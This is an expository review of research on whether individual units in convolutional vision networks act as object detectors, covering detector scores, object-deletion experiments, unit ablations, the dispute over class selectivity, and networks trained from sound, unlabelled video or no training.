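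Removing the labels from a random half of the monarch photographs hardly changes the informedness of unit 1199. Its recall stays at about 94%. The roughly 585 unlabelled monarch photographs that still make it fire now count as false positives, but among more than 700,000 other images they hardly change the false positive rate. At the threshold in the earlier table, informedness falls from 0.8200 to 0.8193, while IoU falls by about half, from 1.3% to 0.7%. When Oikarinen and colleagues varied how often their simulated units fired, most of the failing scores worked well for common concepts but stopped responding for rare ones, and most objects are rare.

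A score that fails a check can still be useful, because the checks only cover names that are too broad or too narrow. The team also compared the scores on units whose meaning they already knew, mostly output units, measuring how well each score ranked the right names above wrong ones. On this measure, a perfect ranking gets 1 and guessing gets close to 0. Correlation did best at 0.88, IoU and balanced accuracy were practically level at 0.81, and average precision (0.69) and precision (0.67) were well behind. Output units may behave differently from hidden ones, so this ranking is less certain than the checks.

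Correlation also needs no threshold for the unit's activation, and thresholds cause much of the trouble with the butterfly and airplane units. None of the three groups in the dispute scored units this way. IoU is the best of the scores they did use, although passing the checks doesn't establish how high it should be. The 4% cut-off that Bau and colleagues use would keep wardrobes (4.2%) in the 2014 results but reject billiard tables and washing machines (3.2%), whose average precision is about three times that of wardrobes. The cut-off was designed for a different network and a different way of setting thresholds, so the comparison mainly shows how arbitrary it is.

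### What counts as a detector

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is "a terminological point". On the strictest view, the term covers only units that separate an object perfectly from everything else. They also describe a more lenient standard, which requires more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at a single threshold, so that recall and precision both exceed one half.

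Nobody disputes that hidden units fail the strict standard. The evidence on the lenient one is more mixed than either side suggests. The butterfly unit fails it at both thresholds in the table. The 60 images that activate the unit most leave out 1,182 butterflies, and the lower threshold, if it admits as many images as the counts allow, lets in 75 non-butterfly images for every butterfly. Whether the unit passes at a threshold in between is unreported, but anyone could check using the activations that Gale and colleagues published.

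The 2014 result for beds does pass, with an average precision of 81.1%. If no threshold gave both recall and precision above one half, the average precision could be at most 75%, because precision could be perfect over the first half of the recall range but no better than 50% over the second. This conclusion assumes that the 81.1% belongs to a single unit, which the paper implies but doesn't state. The result also depends on how common beds are in the SUN photographs, and they are surely more common there than monarchs are in ImageNet. The other seven objects have average precisions below 50%, which doesn't settle whether they pass.

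Both sides could accept most of the measurements. Some units respond much more strongly to one kind of object than to others, and almost all the images that activate them most strongly can contain that object. But if the object is rare, a threshold low enough to catch most instances of it also lets in many more images without it. Such a unit can reasonably be called a detector in the sense that a smoke alarm is one, since smoke alarms also give false alarms. The word is misleading if readers take it to mean that the unit's response alone is enough to tell whether the object is there.

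There is also a factual disagreement about what the units respond to. Gale and colleagues think unit 1199 responds to an unknown feature that is more common in monarch photographs than in others, perhaps a wing pattern or a combination of colours. Bau and colleagues describe unit 150 as responding to airplanes. Scores on annotated photographs can't settle this when the feature and the object nearly always appear together. A bed unit could have an average precision of 81% whether it responds to pillows, folds in cloth or the bed as a whole.

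## Removing objects from images and units from the network

Annotated photographs can show that a unit responds to beds, but not that the network needs the bed, or the unit, to recognise a bedroom. Researchers test this by removing one or the other and checking whether the network's classification changes. Zhou and colleagues removed objects from photographs in 2014, and members of the same group later removed units from scene networks.

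### Deleting parts of a photograph until the label changes

Zhou and colleagues started with photographs that Places-CNN classified correctly and tried to delete as much as possible without changing the answer. Psychologists had used the same approach to find out which parts of a picture people need in order to recognise it. The procedure was:

1. They divided the photograph into segments.
2. For each segment, they made a copy of the photograph without it and ran the copy through the network.
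3. They kept the copy whose score for the correct category had fallen least, so that segment was gone for good.
4. They repeated this with the remaining segments until the network chose a wrong category.

They call what is left at the end a minimal image representation. They deleted each segment by editing the image's gradients (the differences between neighbouring pixels), a common technique in computer graphics. This technique usually fills the gap with a smooth blend of the colours around its edge.

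Zhou's team ran the procedure in two versions. In the first, a program divided each photograph into edges and regions. These segments have no names, so the researchers could only look at the results, and they noticed that bedrooms usually kept the region of the bed and art galleries kept the paintings. In the second, they used the objects that people had outlined in the SUN photographs, which allowed them to count what survived:

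| Scene category | How often the minimal image kept each object |
| --- | --- |
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

The percentages are probably shares of the photographs that originally contained the object. If they were shares of all photographs, at least a quarter of the minimal amusement park images would have to contain both a carousel and a roller coaster, which seems high for images with everything unnecessary removed. Some of the object names overlap, such as "painting" and "picture", so the figures for art galleries could understate how often something on the wall remained.

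Zhou and colleagues conclude that object detection is an important part of how the network recognises scenes. Beds remained in the images three times as often as walls, which does suggest this, but the procedure has several weaknesses.

**Greedy order.** The procedure is greedy, meaning that it makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead. This saves a great deal of computation. An average SUN image has about 17 annotated objects, so the greedy search needs at most 153 runs of the network, while testing every combination of objects would need about 131,000. The cost is that it can miss the smallest sufficient image. Suppose a bedroom contains a bed, a lamp, a bedside table and a wardrobe, and the network gives these scores for "bedroom":

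| Objects in the photograph | Score |
| --- | --- |
| All four | 0.95 |
| All except the bed | 0.93 |
| All except any one of the others | 0.90 |
| Any two of the lamp, table and wardrobe | 0.40 (wrong label) |
| The bed alone | 0.80 |

The greedy search deletes the bed first, because removing it lowers the score by only 0.02. It then has to keep the other three objects, although the bed alone would have been enough. In photographs like this, the survival rate understates how useful the bed is. The search can delete an object early because other objects provide the same evidence, even if the network relies on that object in other photographs.

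After a few deletions, the picture is mostly smooth blur with one or two objects in it. Places-CNN was never trained on pictures like this, so its answers may depend partly on the blur. For instance, if the network tended to label blurry pictures "bedroom", it could still classify a bedroom correctly after almost everything in the picture had been deleted. The researchers could have checked this by recording the labels the network gives to pictures with every object deleted.

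A bed usually covers much more of a photograph than a window does. Deleting a large segment changes more pixels and probably lowers the score more, whatever the segment shows, so large objects should survive longer. Walls are also large but survived in only 28% of cases, which suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. However, a plain wall has almost no gradients to remove, so deleting it may barely change the picture. A fair baseline, which Zhou's team don't report, would delete patches that match the bed in size and amount of detail but don't contain it.

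Current methods avoid some of these problems by limiting what they remove. In *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (2026), the language model GPT-4o lists the objects in a scene but leaves out background such as sky, ground and walls, because these take up so much of the image that removing them distorts the scene. The pipeline also discards any object that covers more than 30% of the image, and slightly enlarges the outline of each remaining object so that removal leaves no edges behind. A bed 150 pixels wide and 100 high covers 29% of Places-CNN's 227 × 227 pixel input, so the pipeline would discard the same bed in a slightly closer photograph. The pipeline then measures how much a description of the scene changes when one object is missing, not whether a classifier's label changes.

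### Removing one kind of object from an otherwise complete scene

The objects in a minimal image are enough for the network to label the scene correctly, but this doesn't show whether the network would fail if only one of them, such as a bed, were removed from the full image. *Indoor Scene Recognition in 3D* (2020) runs this kind of test on a network that classifies rooms from 3D scans, which are sets of points in space. The researchers deleted all the points belonging to one class of object from the test scans, without changing the trained network, and measured how its recall changed for each type of room.

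Removing beds greatly reduced recall for bedrooms, which fits the 2014 result. Removing bathtubs didn't change recall for bathrooms. A bathtub is strong evidence of a bathroom, but the network evidently had enough other evidence. Removing chairs improved recall for hallways, apparently because chairs had led the network to confuse hallways with other rooms. Removing walls or floors reduced recall at least slightly for almost every type of room, which the researchers take as a sign that the overall shape of a scene matters.

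Walls therefore seem more important here than in the 2014 study, but the networks receive different information. A wall in a 3D scan defines the room's shape, whereas a wall in a photograph may be a plain area of colour. The bathtub result also shows that a network can do without an object that is the best single clue to a scene, so an object's informativeness may not predict whether the network needs it.

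### Learning which objects to keep

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scene Essence*, replaced both the greedy search and the crude deletion. Their system first detects the objects in a photograph. A graph neural network, which treats each object as a node and passes information between all the nodes, then sorts the objects into essential and minor ones. An inpainter, a separate network trained to fill gaps in photographs with plausible content, paints over the minor objects. Finally, a classifier has to name the scene from the result. Training minimises

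$$
\text{loss} = -\ln(\text{probability of the correct scene}) + \lambda \times (\text{share of objects kept})
$$

The first term penalises erasing objects the classifier needs, and the second penalises keeping objects it doesn't need. The background always stays, so the "essence" of a hotel room might be the room itself plus a sofa and a bed.

To test the results, Qiu and colleagues trained a separate network, ResNet-18, on the 365 scene categories of a later version of Places. It had no part in choosing the objects. Its accuracy was:

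| Test images | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original photographs | 54.74% |
| Only the essential objects and the background | 53.95% |
| The same, with one more object erased at random | 17.11% |
| Same number of objects, chosen by a gradient-based saliency map | 32.65% |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the system erased 58% of the detected objects, and the accuracy of the separate network fell by less than one percentage point. When one of the remaining objects was also erased, the network lost at least two-thirds of its correct answers. The 112 people who viewed the edited pictures accepted the scene label for 99.5% of the Places pictures with all the essential objects, but for only 24% after one more object was erased.

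These results are much better evidence than the 2014 survival rates that a few objects are enough to identify a scene, because the pictures look natural and a second network's results agree. They don't establish the suggestion by Qiu's team that the kept objects are indispensable in the original photograph. A bathroom reduced to a bathtub and a background would surely be misclassified without the bathtub, but the 3D network did perfectly well without bathtubs when everything else was in place. Erasing one of the kept objects from the complete photograph would have tested whether it was indispensable there.

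The kept objects look indispensable partly because of the penalty. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the share of erased objects only from 58% to 64%, but reduced the accuracy of the system's own classifier from 55.2% to 9.6%. At 0.5, the system was therefore already close to the point where losing one more object would ruin its accuracy. Accuracy also fell to 43.8% when the researchers withheld the objects' coordinates from the system, so knowing which objects were present was less useful without knowing their locations.

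### Switching off units in a scene network

Deleting a bed from a photograph changes the response of every unit that draws on that part of the image, so it can't show which of those units the network was using to classify the scene. To find that out, researchers have to remove units from the network and leave the photograph intact.

Bau and colleagues removed a unit from the 512-unit last convolutional layer of their scene-trained VGG-16 by setting its output to zero for every image, without changing or retraining the rest of the network. They then measured how well the network could still tell one scene category from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50%.

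For the category "ski resort", the four units whose individual removal did the most damage were units that matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed larger groups:

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 categories (chance 0.27%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
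| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Nearly all of the network's ability to recognise ski resorts depends on 4% of the layer's units. Across the 365 categories, removing the 20 most important units for a category reduces its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowers it by only 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on separate validation images, so the result isn't due to picking units that happened to matter for a few test photographs.

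The balanced scale makes the damage look smaller than it is. Suppose the test counts a photograph as a ski resort only when that is the network's top prediction. The intact network rarely makes this prediction for other scenes, so nearly all of its errors are ski resorts it misses. A score of 81.4% then means that the network finds about 63% of the ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%.

The 77.7% calls for more caution. With only 20 units left, the network misclassifies almost 98% of all photographs, and it may label many of them "ski resort". The balanced test gives ski resorts the same weight as the other 364 categories together, so a network would score about 78% if it found 90% of the ski resorts but also applied the label to a third of the other photographs. The 20 units separate ski resorts from other scenes fairly well, but a network with only those units wouldn't reliably detect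 ski resorts in a collection where they are rare.

Overall accuracy changed very little partly because ski resorts are only one of the 365 categories. Even if the network went from recognising all of them to recognising none, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 percentage points. It fell by 0.7, so most of the fall came from other categories. This makes sense if the 20 units include ones for snow and mountains, which would also help the network recognise other winter and mountain scenes.

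Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detection in this layer isn't spurious and that the units break the recognition of each scene into simpler problems. The ablations support the first claim well. The researchers chose the units by how much damage removing them caused, without regard to their names, yet the four most important units for ski resorts were labeled as snow, mountain, house and tree units. The second claim depends on accurate names, and the IoU scores behind them are often low. A unit labeled "snow" may respond to any large white surface.

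The group also found that units important to many scene categories match concepts better than units important to one category or none. One would expect this of object units, since an object such as a tree appears in many kinds of scene. The finding matters in the dispute below.

Further evidence comes from adversarial attacks, which change a photograph slightly, in ways people can't see, so that a network misclassifies it. One attack made the network label a ski resort as a bedroom. The responses of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, and units for beds, heads and sofas responded in places where the photograph showed none of those things. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those found by ablation to be important to the original and the false category. The attack searches for any change that flips the label, yet it works largely through these units.

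Zeroing a unit without retraining measures how much the trained network relies on that unit, not whether the task requires it. Other networks could probably do the task without such a unit, and so could the same network after more training. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that performance could recover to within 4 percentage points of its original level even after about 80% of the filters in a network's most important layers were removed. The same study found that some units mattered for most classes, some for only a few, and some not at all, and that some features were represented in several units.

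### Do selective units matter more than others?

Two years before the ski resort experiment, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind had reached what seemed to be the opposite conclusion in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They removed units from three networks trained to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and ImageNet photographs. They measured each unit's class selectivity with essentially the CCMAS score that Gale and colleagues later criticised. This score is the difference between the unit's average activation for its strongest class and its average for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. It runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one.

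If a network depends most on its selective units, removing them should increase its errors more than removing other units. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

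Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that had memorised random labels were much more sensitive to the removal of units than networks that had learned real patterns. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that performed best on new images were also less sensitive to the removal of units than the five that performed worst. The team suggested that networks that perform well on new images avoid depending on individual units, and that highly selective units may not be necessary for good performance. If so, a researcher who studies a network's bed and lamp units could be studying its least important units.

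Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba replied a few months later in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They accepted and reproduced the finding about overall accuracy, but argued that it hides the effects on individual classes. Their main example is a bed unit in the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories. Removing it lowers overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowers accuracy for youth hostels by 23 points and for bedrooms by 15. Averaged over all 365 categories, those two drops come to 0.1 points, about half of the overall loss.

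Removing a waterfall unit has an even larger effect, lowering accuracy for the waterfall category by 50 points and also reducing it for fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowers accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category, although removing any single unit changes overall accuracy by less than 1 point. Removing the five units that matter most to a category lowers its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowers it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units makes almost no difference.

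Some of these numbers are inflated because each one is the worst result out of 365. If removing a unit changed the network's answer for 5% of the 200 test photographs in each category, with gains and losses equally likely, accuracy in a typical category would change by about 1.6 points, and the worst category would lose nearly 5 by chance. Losses of 15, 23 and 50 points are far larger than that. A loss just over 10 points is harder to explain by chance than one of 5, but part of it could still be noise, so the "more than half of the units" result is less certain than the bed and waterfall examples. The researchers also seem to have used the same photographs to choose the most damaging groups of units and to measure the damage. The ski resort experiment avoided this problem.

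In the reply, the researchers also tested which properties of a unit predict the damage from removing it. Removing a highly class-selective unit lowers overall accuracy less than removing a less selective one, as the DeepMind team had found, but it lowers accuracy more for the worst-affected class. Class selectivity predicts this largest loss for a class better than the unit's match with a visual concept does. The researchers attribute this to concept units spreading their contribution over many classes.

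Both results are correct, then, and the disagreement is about what "important" means. But the reply explains the DeepMind results on ImageNet better than those on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so averaging can hide a large loss in one of them. CIFAR-10 has only ten, so a unit whose removal cost one class 50 points would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, which would be hard to miss. The correlation of −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network therefore needs some other explanation.

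Part of the negative correlation may come from setting units to zero. A highly selective unit is already at or near zero for most images, so setting it to zero changes little or nothing for those images. An unselective unit is active for many more images, so removing it disturbs the network more often. Morcos and colleagues also tried fixing each unit at its average activation, which did more damage, and they used zero for all their experiments. Fixing a selective unit at its average would disturb the network more than setting it to zero, because it would add a false signal to every image that normally leaves the unit inactive. It would be useful to know whether the negative correlation remains when units are fixed at their averages.

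The two groups also measure a different kind of selectivity from the one in the 2014 claim. A bed unit in a scene network is selective for an object, while the index measures selectivity for one of the network's output classes. Suppose people appear in 100 of 365 scene categories, and a perfect person unit has an average activation of 10 for those categories and 1 for the rest. Its class selectivity is only 0.49. A unit that averages 10 for operating rooms and 1 for everything else scores 0.82, even if it merely responds to green cloth. The DeepMind team acknowledge that they didn't examine selectivity for features, but suggest their results may extend to it.

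### Training a network without selective units

Removing units one at a time can't show whether a network needs selective units in general. If several units carry the same information, removing one does little damage, even if the network relies heavily on them as a group. Even when removing a unit does a lot of damage, a network trained differently might have solved the problem without any such unit.

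Leavitt and Morcos avoided both problems in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). They added a term to the training loss that discouraged class selectivity, instead of removing selective units after training. The network therefore had to learn the task with less selectivity. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they report that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. They suggest that studying selectivity in single neurons may mislead people trying to understand how a network works. The article also mentions contrary evidence from 2019, when other researchers found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

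This is a stronger test than ablation of whether selectivity is necessary. It doesn't undermine the ski resort result, because a network that could have learned to do without snow units may still rely on them once it has them. For object units in scene networks, the closest evidence is the AlexNet-type network trained with batch normalisation, which had far fewer units matching a concept but slightly higher accuracy. That suggests scene classification doesn't require many object units either. But batch normalisation changes many things about training besides the units, so a penalty specifically on object units would be a better test. The experiments on class selectivity didn't include one.

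### Selectivity and causal role in the 2026 literature

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat this dispute as an example of a more general mistake. They argue that selectivity and causal contribution are evidence for different claims, and that neither is enough to explain how a network performs a computation. A network can contain information that it never uses, so finding a unit that responds to beds isn't evidence that later layers use its response.

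They also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if removing it changes the output, but it could still play any of several roles. In their example, temporarily silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird soon recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs the regions that receive signals from it, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself does.

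The same could be true of a zeroed unit in VGG-16. The later layers have learned to work with the snow unit's output, so some of the damage to ski resort recognition could come from its unusual absence. To show that a unit's role is to signal that a bed is present, researchers would need to test predictions that other explanations don't make. For example, removing a bed unit should hurt recognition of bedrooms where the bed is visible, but not of bedrooms photographed from the bed towards the window. An ablation score for the whole category can't distinguish these cases. Hu and colleagues set out requirements for such claims but report no new experiments.

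One work they cite as evidence that selectivity predicts importance poorly doesn't quite support that claim. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, studied 35 trained vision networks with a method from brain imaging. They showed each network pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, objects, written characters and scrambled images, and called a unit face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories. Every trained network had units selective for faces, bodies and scenes. None of 20 untrained networks had all three at the same strict threshold, so training was needed to produce them all.

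However, the units' responses didn't match those of the human brain areas with the same preference. Across 515 photographs, the responses of the human areas for faces, bodies and places were almost identical from person to person, with correlations of 0.98 to 1.01 after correction for noise, which can push the figure slightly above 1. The best network's correlations were 0.25 to 0.32 lower, partly because the responses of face-selective units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces, and those of body-selective units depended heavily on whether limbs were visible. When the researchers used a second standard set of pictures to find the selective units, they got very different units. A label such as "face unit" depends on the pictures used to assign it, just as the names in the 2014 study depended on which photographs people saw.

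Dipani and Ratan Murty also removed all the units selective for a category, but they measured how well a layer's units could predict human brain responses, not how well the network could classify images. Removing the selective units barely affected the predictions, while the selective units alone did much worse than the full set. They fitted a new statistical model after each removal, so the remaining units could make up for the missing ones. Bau's group made no such adjustment when they removed the snow unit. The preprint is good evidence that information about faces and scenes is spread widely across a layer, but it doesn't test whether the network itself relies on its selective units.

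If information is spread across many units, a single unit may be the wrong thing to remove. Suppose $a$ is the strength of a network's evidence for a bed and $b$ is the strength of its evidence for a lamp, and two units store $a + b$ and $a - b$. For $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the units have the values 4 and 2. Later layers can recover $a$ as half the sum and $b$ as half the difference. Setting the first unit to zero makes them recover the wrong values, $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, and a researcher would conclude that the network doesn't separate beds from lamps. But subtracting 3 from both units removes only the bed evidence, because later layers then recover $a = 0$ and $b = 1$.

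Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for hidden separations of this kind. They searched for a subspace, a set of combinations of units, for each of two functions. The standard of proof was a double dissociation, in which removing one subspace impairs the first function and spares the second, and removing the other does the reverse. They applied it to small recurrent networks, which process information over time, trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. The results below are for two unrelated tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. A score of 0 means no double dissociation:

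| What the researchers removed | Networks with softplus units | Networks with tanh units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotating the axes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a more flexible linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus and tanh are functions that turn a unit's input into its response. In the tanh networks, removing individual units damaged performance on both tasks so much that there seemed to be no separation, yet the subspaces separated the tasks fairly clearly. In the softplus networks, individual units already separated the tasks well.

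Saha and colleagues also report that pretrained vision models keep content (the scene and its objects) and style (colours and textures) in separate subspaces, even though the same units take part in both. Their evidence for vision models is weaker because it shows what information each subspace contains, but not whether the network uses it. They checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in each subspace shared its content or its style. Content and style are also less specific functions than detecting a bed.

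The softplus column is probably more relevant to scene networks, because softplus is a smooth version of the rectification in AlexNet and VGG-16. The large losses from removing single bed and waterfall units suggest that the unit axes in scene networks also line up, at least partly, with something the networks use. But the recurrent networks are tiny, and their tasks don't involve photographs. Also, neither ablation study of scene networks compared removing a bed unit with removing the best "bed" direction in the same layer. Removing the direction might impair bedroom recognition as much while harming recognition of other scenes less.

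## Comparing networks trained without scene labels

Removing units shows what a trained network relies on, but not why those units developed. Zhou and colleagues attributed them to the scene labels. Testing that explanation requires networks that were trained without scene labels or not trained at all. ImageNet-CNN isn't enough, because people supplied its labels too.

### What "without object supervision" means

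Places-CNN was trained without object labels, but its scene labels still contain information about objects. Researchers could train a book detector on photographs labelled "contains books", without marking where the books are, which is called weak supervision. "Bookstore" is a slightly noisier version of the same label, since nearly every bookstore photograph contains books and most other photographs don't. No single scene label implies a lamp as strongly, because lamps appear in bedrooms, hotel rooms and living rooms. A lamp unit is therefore better evidence than a bookcase unit that a network can learn to detect an object without labels for it.

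People also supervise a network to some degree when they choose its training images. Le and colleagues make this point about an earlier network that learned to detect faces from unlabelled photographs, all of which were aligned pictures of faces. The same applies to the Places photographs, which workers had screened.

The comparison networks differ in how much of this help they had:

| Network | Training signal | What people still supplied |
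| --- | --- | --- |
| Places-CNN | 205 scene categories | Labels that imply some objects, and selected photographs |
| Sound network | The sound that accompanies a video frame | The choice of what to film |
| Le's network | The frame itself | The choice of what to film |
| Image generator | Unlabelled photographs of kitchens | The choice of kitchens |
| Untrained network | None | The architecture |

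The networks in the table differ in their training photographs as well as their training signal, so a difference in object units can't be attributed to the labels alone. The ideal comparison would change only the training signal and keep the photographs and architecture the same.

### Predicting sound from a video frame

Owens, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Sight from Sound*, extended their earlier conference paper, *Ambient Sound Provides Supervision for Visual Learning*. They trained a network to predict what a scene sounds like from a single frame of video. They used 360,000 Flickr videos, many of them personal recordings, and took ten frames from each:

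1. They split 3.75 seconds of the soundtrack into 32 frequency bands, roughly as the human inner ear does.
2. They summarised the sound as 502 numbers, including the average level of each band and how closely pairs of bands rise and fall together.
3. They sorted the summaries into 30 clusters of similar sounds and dropped the half of the frames whose sounds were furthest from the centre of their cluster.
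4. They trained an AlexNet-type network to predict the cluster from the frame alone.

Nobody named the clusters in advance, but many match recognisable situations, such as crowds talking, children indoors, or water and wind. The network chose the right cluster for 15.8% of test frames, compared with 6.6% for always choosing the most common one.

The team then looked for object units in conv5 with a modified version of the 2014 labelling task, using each unit's top 60 out of 200,000 video frames. Three workers said whether many of the cropped regions contained the same object and, if so, marked the frames that did. A unit counted as an object unit if at least 36 of its top 60 frames (60%) contained the object.

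| Training signal | Object units out of 256 |
| --- | --- |
| Scene labels (Places) | 117 |
| Ambient sound | 91 |
| Tracking image content from frame to frame | 72 |
| Camera motion | 27 |

The scene network had 117 object detectors, fewer than the 141 in the 2014 paper, even though the cut-off for counting a unit as a detector fell from 75% to 60%. Part of the drop may be because workers could now answer that the images had no common object. The test images were also different.

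A fifth network had learned to predict the relative position of two image patches. Many of its units responded to positions instead of objects, including one that responded most strongly to the upper-left corner.

The sound network's 91 object units are good evidence that a network can develop such units without human labels. The gap of 26 between the sound and scene networks is a poor estimate of what the labels added. The sound network used batch normalisation, and when Bau's group added this to a scene network, the number of matched units fell considerably. On the other hand, the test frames came from the same collection of videos that the sound network had learned from. When Owens and colleagues repeated the count with images from SUN and ImageNet, the sound network had 67 object units and the tracking network 61, so the sound network's lead shrank from 19 to 6. They don't give the scene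 network's count on those images. The tracking and camera-motion networks were also trained on much smaller crops than they were tested on, which may have lowered their totals.

### Which objects the sound network responds to

Many of the sound network's units respond to people, including babies and crowds, and others respond to waterfalls. The tracking network's units respond mostly to grass, ground and water. To check whether the sound network's units respond more to things that make noise, one of the researchers marked which objects have a characteristic sound in the videos. Fireworks didn't qualify, because their clips mostly contained wind or speech. Of the sound network's 91 object units, 49 (54%) respond to objects with a characteristic sound, compared with 26 of the scene network's 117 (22%). The researchers also listened to the top 30 clips for each unit. The unit's object was audible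 in 43.7% of the sound network's clips and 16.9% of the scene network's. When a unit responded to an object with a characteristic sound, that sound was audible 81.2% of the time for the sound network and 75.9% for the scene network.

This fits Zhou and colleagues' explanation for scenes, that a network develops units for the objects that help it predict its target. A simpler possibility is that a network trained on home videos would develop units for people whatever it had to predict, because the videos are full of people.

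The team's control experiment counts against this. They replaced the sound summary with a summary of the frame's textures, based on small recurring patterns called textons, and trained a network to predict clusters of these texture summaries. Its units rarely responded to objects, and mostly picked out things like grass and water. If seeing many people were enough to produce units for them, this network should have had some. Their explanation is that a network can work out textures directly from the pixels without recognising anything, whereas the sound of a crowd stays much the same when the light or the camera angle changes. This experiment comes closest of those here to the test missing from the 2014 study, because it changes the training target but keeps the same kind of image. It would be stronger if the team had reported a count of the object units.

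The sound also carries information about objects. A cluster of speech sounds implies a person much as the scene label "bookstore" implies books, although no person had to assign it. The team also trained a network on sound labels that people had assigned, in 527 categories, and tested its features on recognising 20 kinds of object in photographs. With pool5 responses, its mean average precision was 55.6%, compared with 47.5% to 48.8% for networks trained on unlabelled sound from the same videos and 65.6% for one trained on ImageNet. However, the annotators watched the videos while labelling the sounds, so what they saw probably influenced the labels.

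### A face unit from unlabelled frames

Le's network was trained without labels or sound. The team took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network to reconstruct the frame from its own internal responses, with a penalty that kept those responses sparse. They did not select the frames for faces, and a standard face detector found faces in fewer than 3% of 100,000 sampled patches.

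To test the units, the team used 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces from a collection called Labeled Faces in the Wild and the rest were objects from ImageNet. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the best accuracy:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network before training | 67.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% |
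| Best unit after training without face images | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as filters | 74.0% |
| Best unit in the trained network | 81.7% |

The best unit makes about 6,800 errors, roughly half as many as always answering "no face" would. The team chose the best unit and threshold on the same images they used to report accuracy. This inflates every figure except the 64.8%, so the comparisons between rows are more reliable than the 81.7%. The same method found units for cat faces and human bodies, with accuracies of about 75% and 77%.

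The faces and the objects came from different collections, so a unit could partly separate them by contrast or background. A reviewer raised this objection to a similar test in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, a study of a network trained without faces. The concern seems justified, since one of Le's patch filters reaches 74.0% accuracy without any learning. But removing the face images from training lowered the best unit's accuracy by 9 points, which contrast and background can't easily explain. This drop is the best evidence that the unit learned something from faces.

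### Object units in a network that makes pictures

To test whether object units depend on labels for hundreds of kinds of scenes, Bau and colleagues examined a generative adversarial network trained on 2.2 million photographs of kitchens. In such a network, a generator turns random numbers into pictures while a second network learns to tell those pictures from real photographs. The researchers matched the network's units to objects with the same program and 4% IoU cut-off they had used for VGG-16, but drew the outlines on the generated pictures.

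The best matches were in layer 5 of 15. Of its 512 units, 19 match objects, 41 match parts of objects, six match colours and one matches a material. The other 445 units, or 87%, fall below the cut-off. For VGG-16, the paper counts kinds of object instead of units, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

These units are active before the picture exists, so a unit that is active where a lampshade will appear helps to draw the lampshade rather than detect it. The researchers tested this in a second generator, trained on photographs of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls and windows where the trees had been. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky.

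If every photograph shows a kitchen, the label "kitchen" never varies, so the network can't learn anything from it. The generator therefore shows that object units don't require a set of scene categories. Someone still had to collect the kitchen photographs, which is the kind of help Le's team described. The generator also has to reproduce objects that are common in its photographs, even those that don't distinguish kitchens from other rooms, so its units may follow an object's frequency more closely than those of Places-CNN do. Bau's team don't report a correlation that would test this.

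### Networks with no training

The 2014 study had no untrained network for comparison. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Baek, Song and colleagues showed greyscale pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces to 100 copies of AlexNet with random weights. The pictures had similar brightness, contrast and size across the categories. On average, 250 conv5 units per network responded significantly more to faces than to every other category.

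The 250 face units can't be compared directly with the 256 units in Places-CNN's pool5, because Baek's team count each position of each activation map as a separate unit. That gives 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units in conv5, so the 250 are 0.6% of the layer. The team also found that no single filter produces most of them. All the positions in a map share the same weights, so differences between positions must come largely from the part of the picture each one covers. By the definition used for Places-CNN, where a unit is a whole filter, this result isn't evidence of a face unit.

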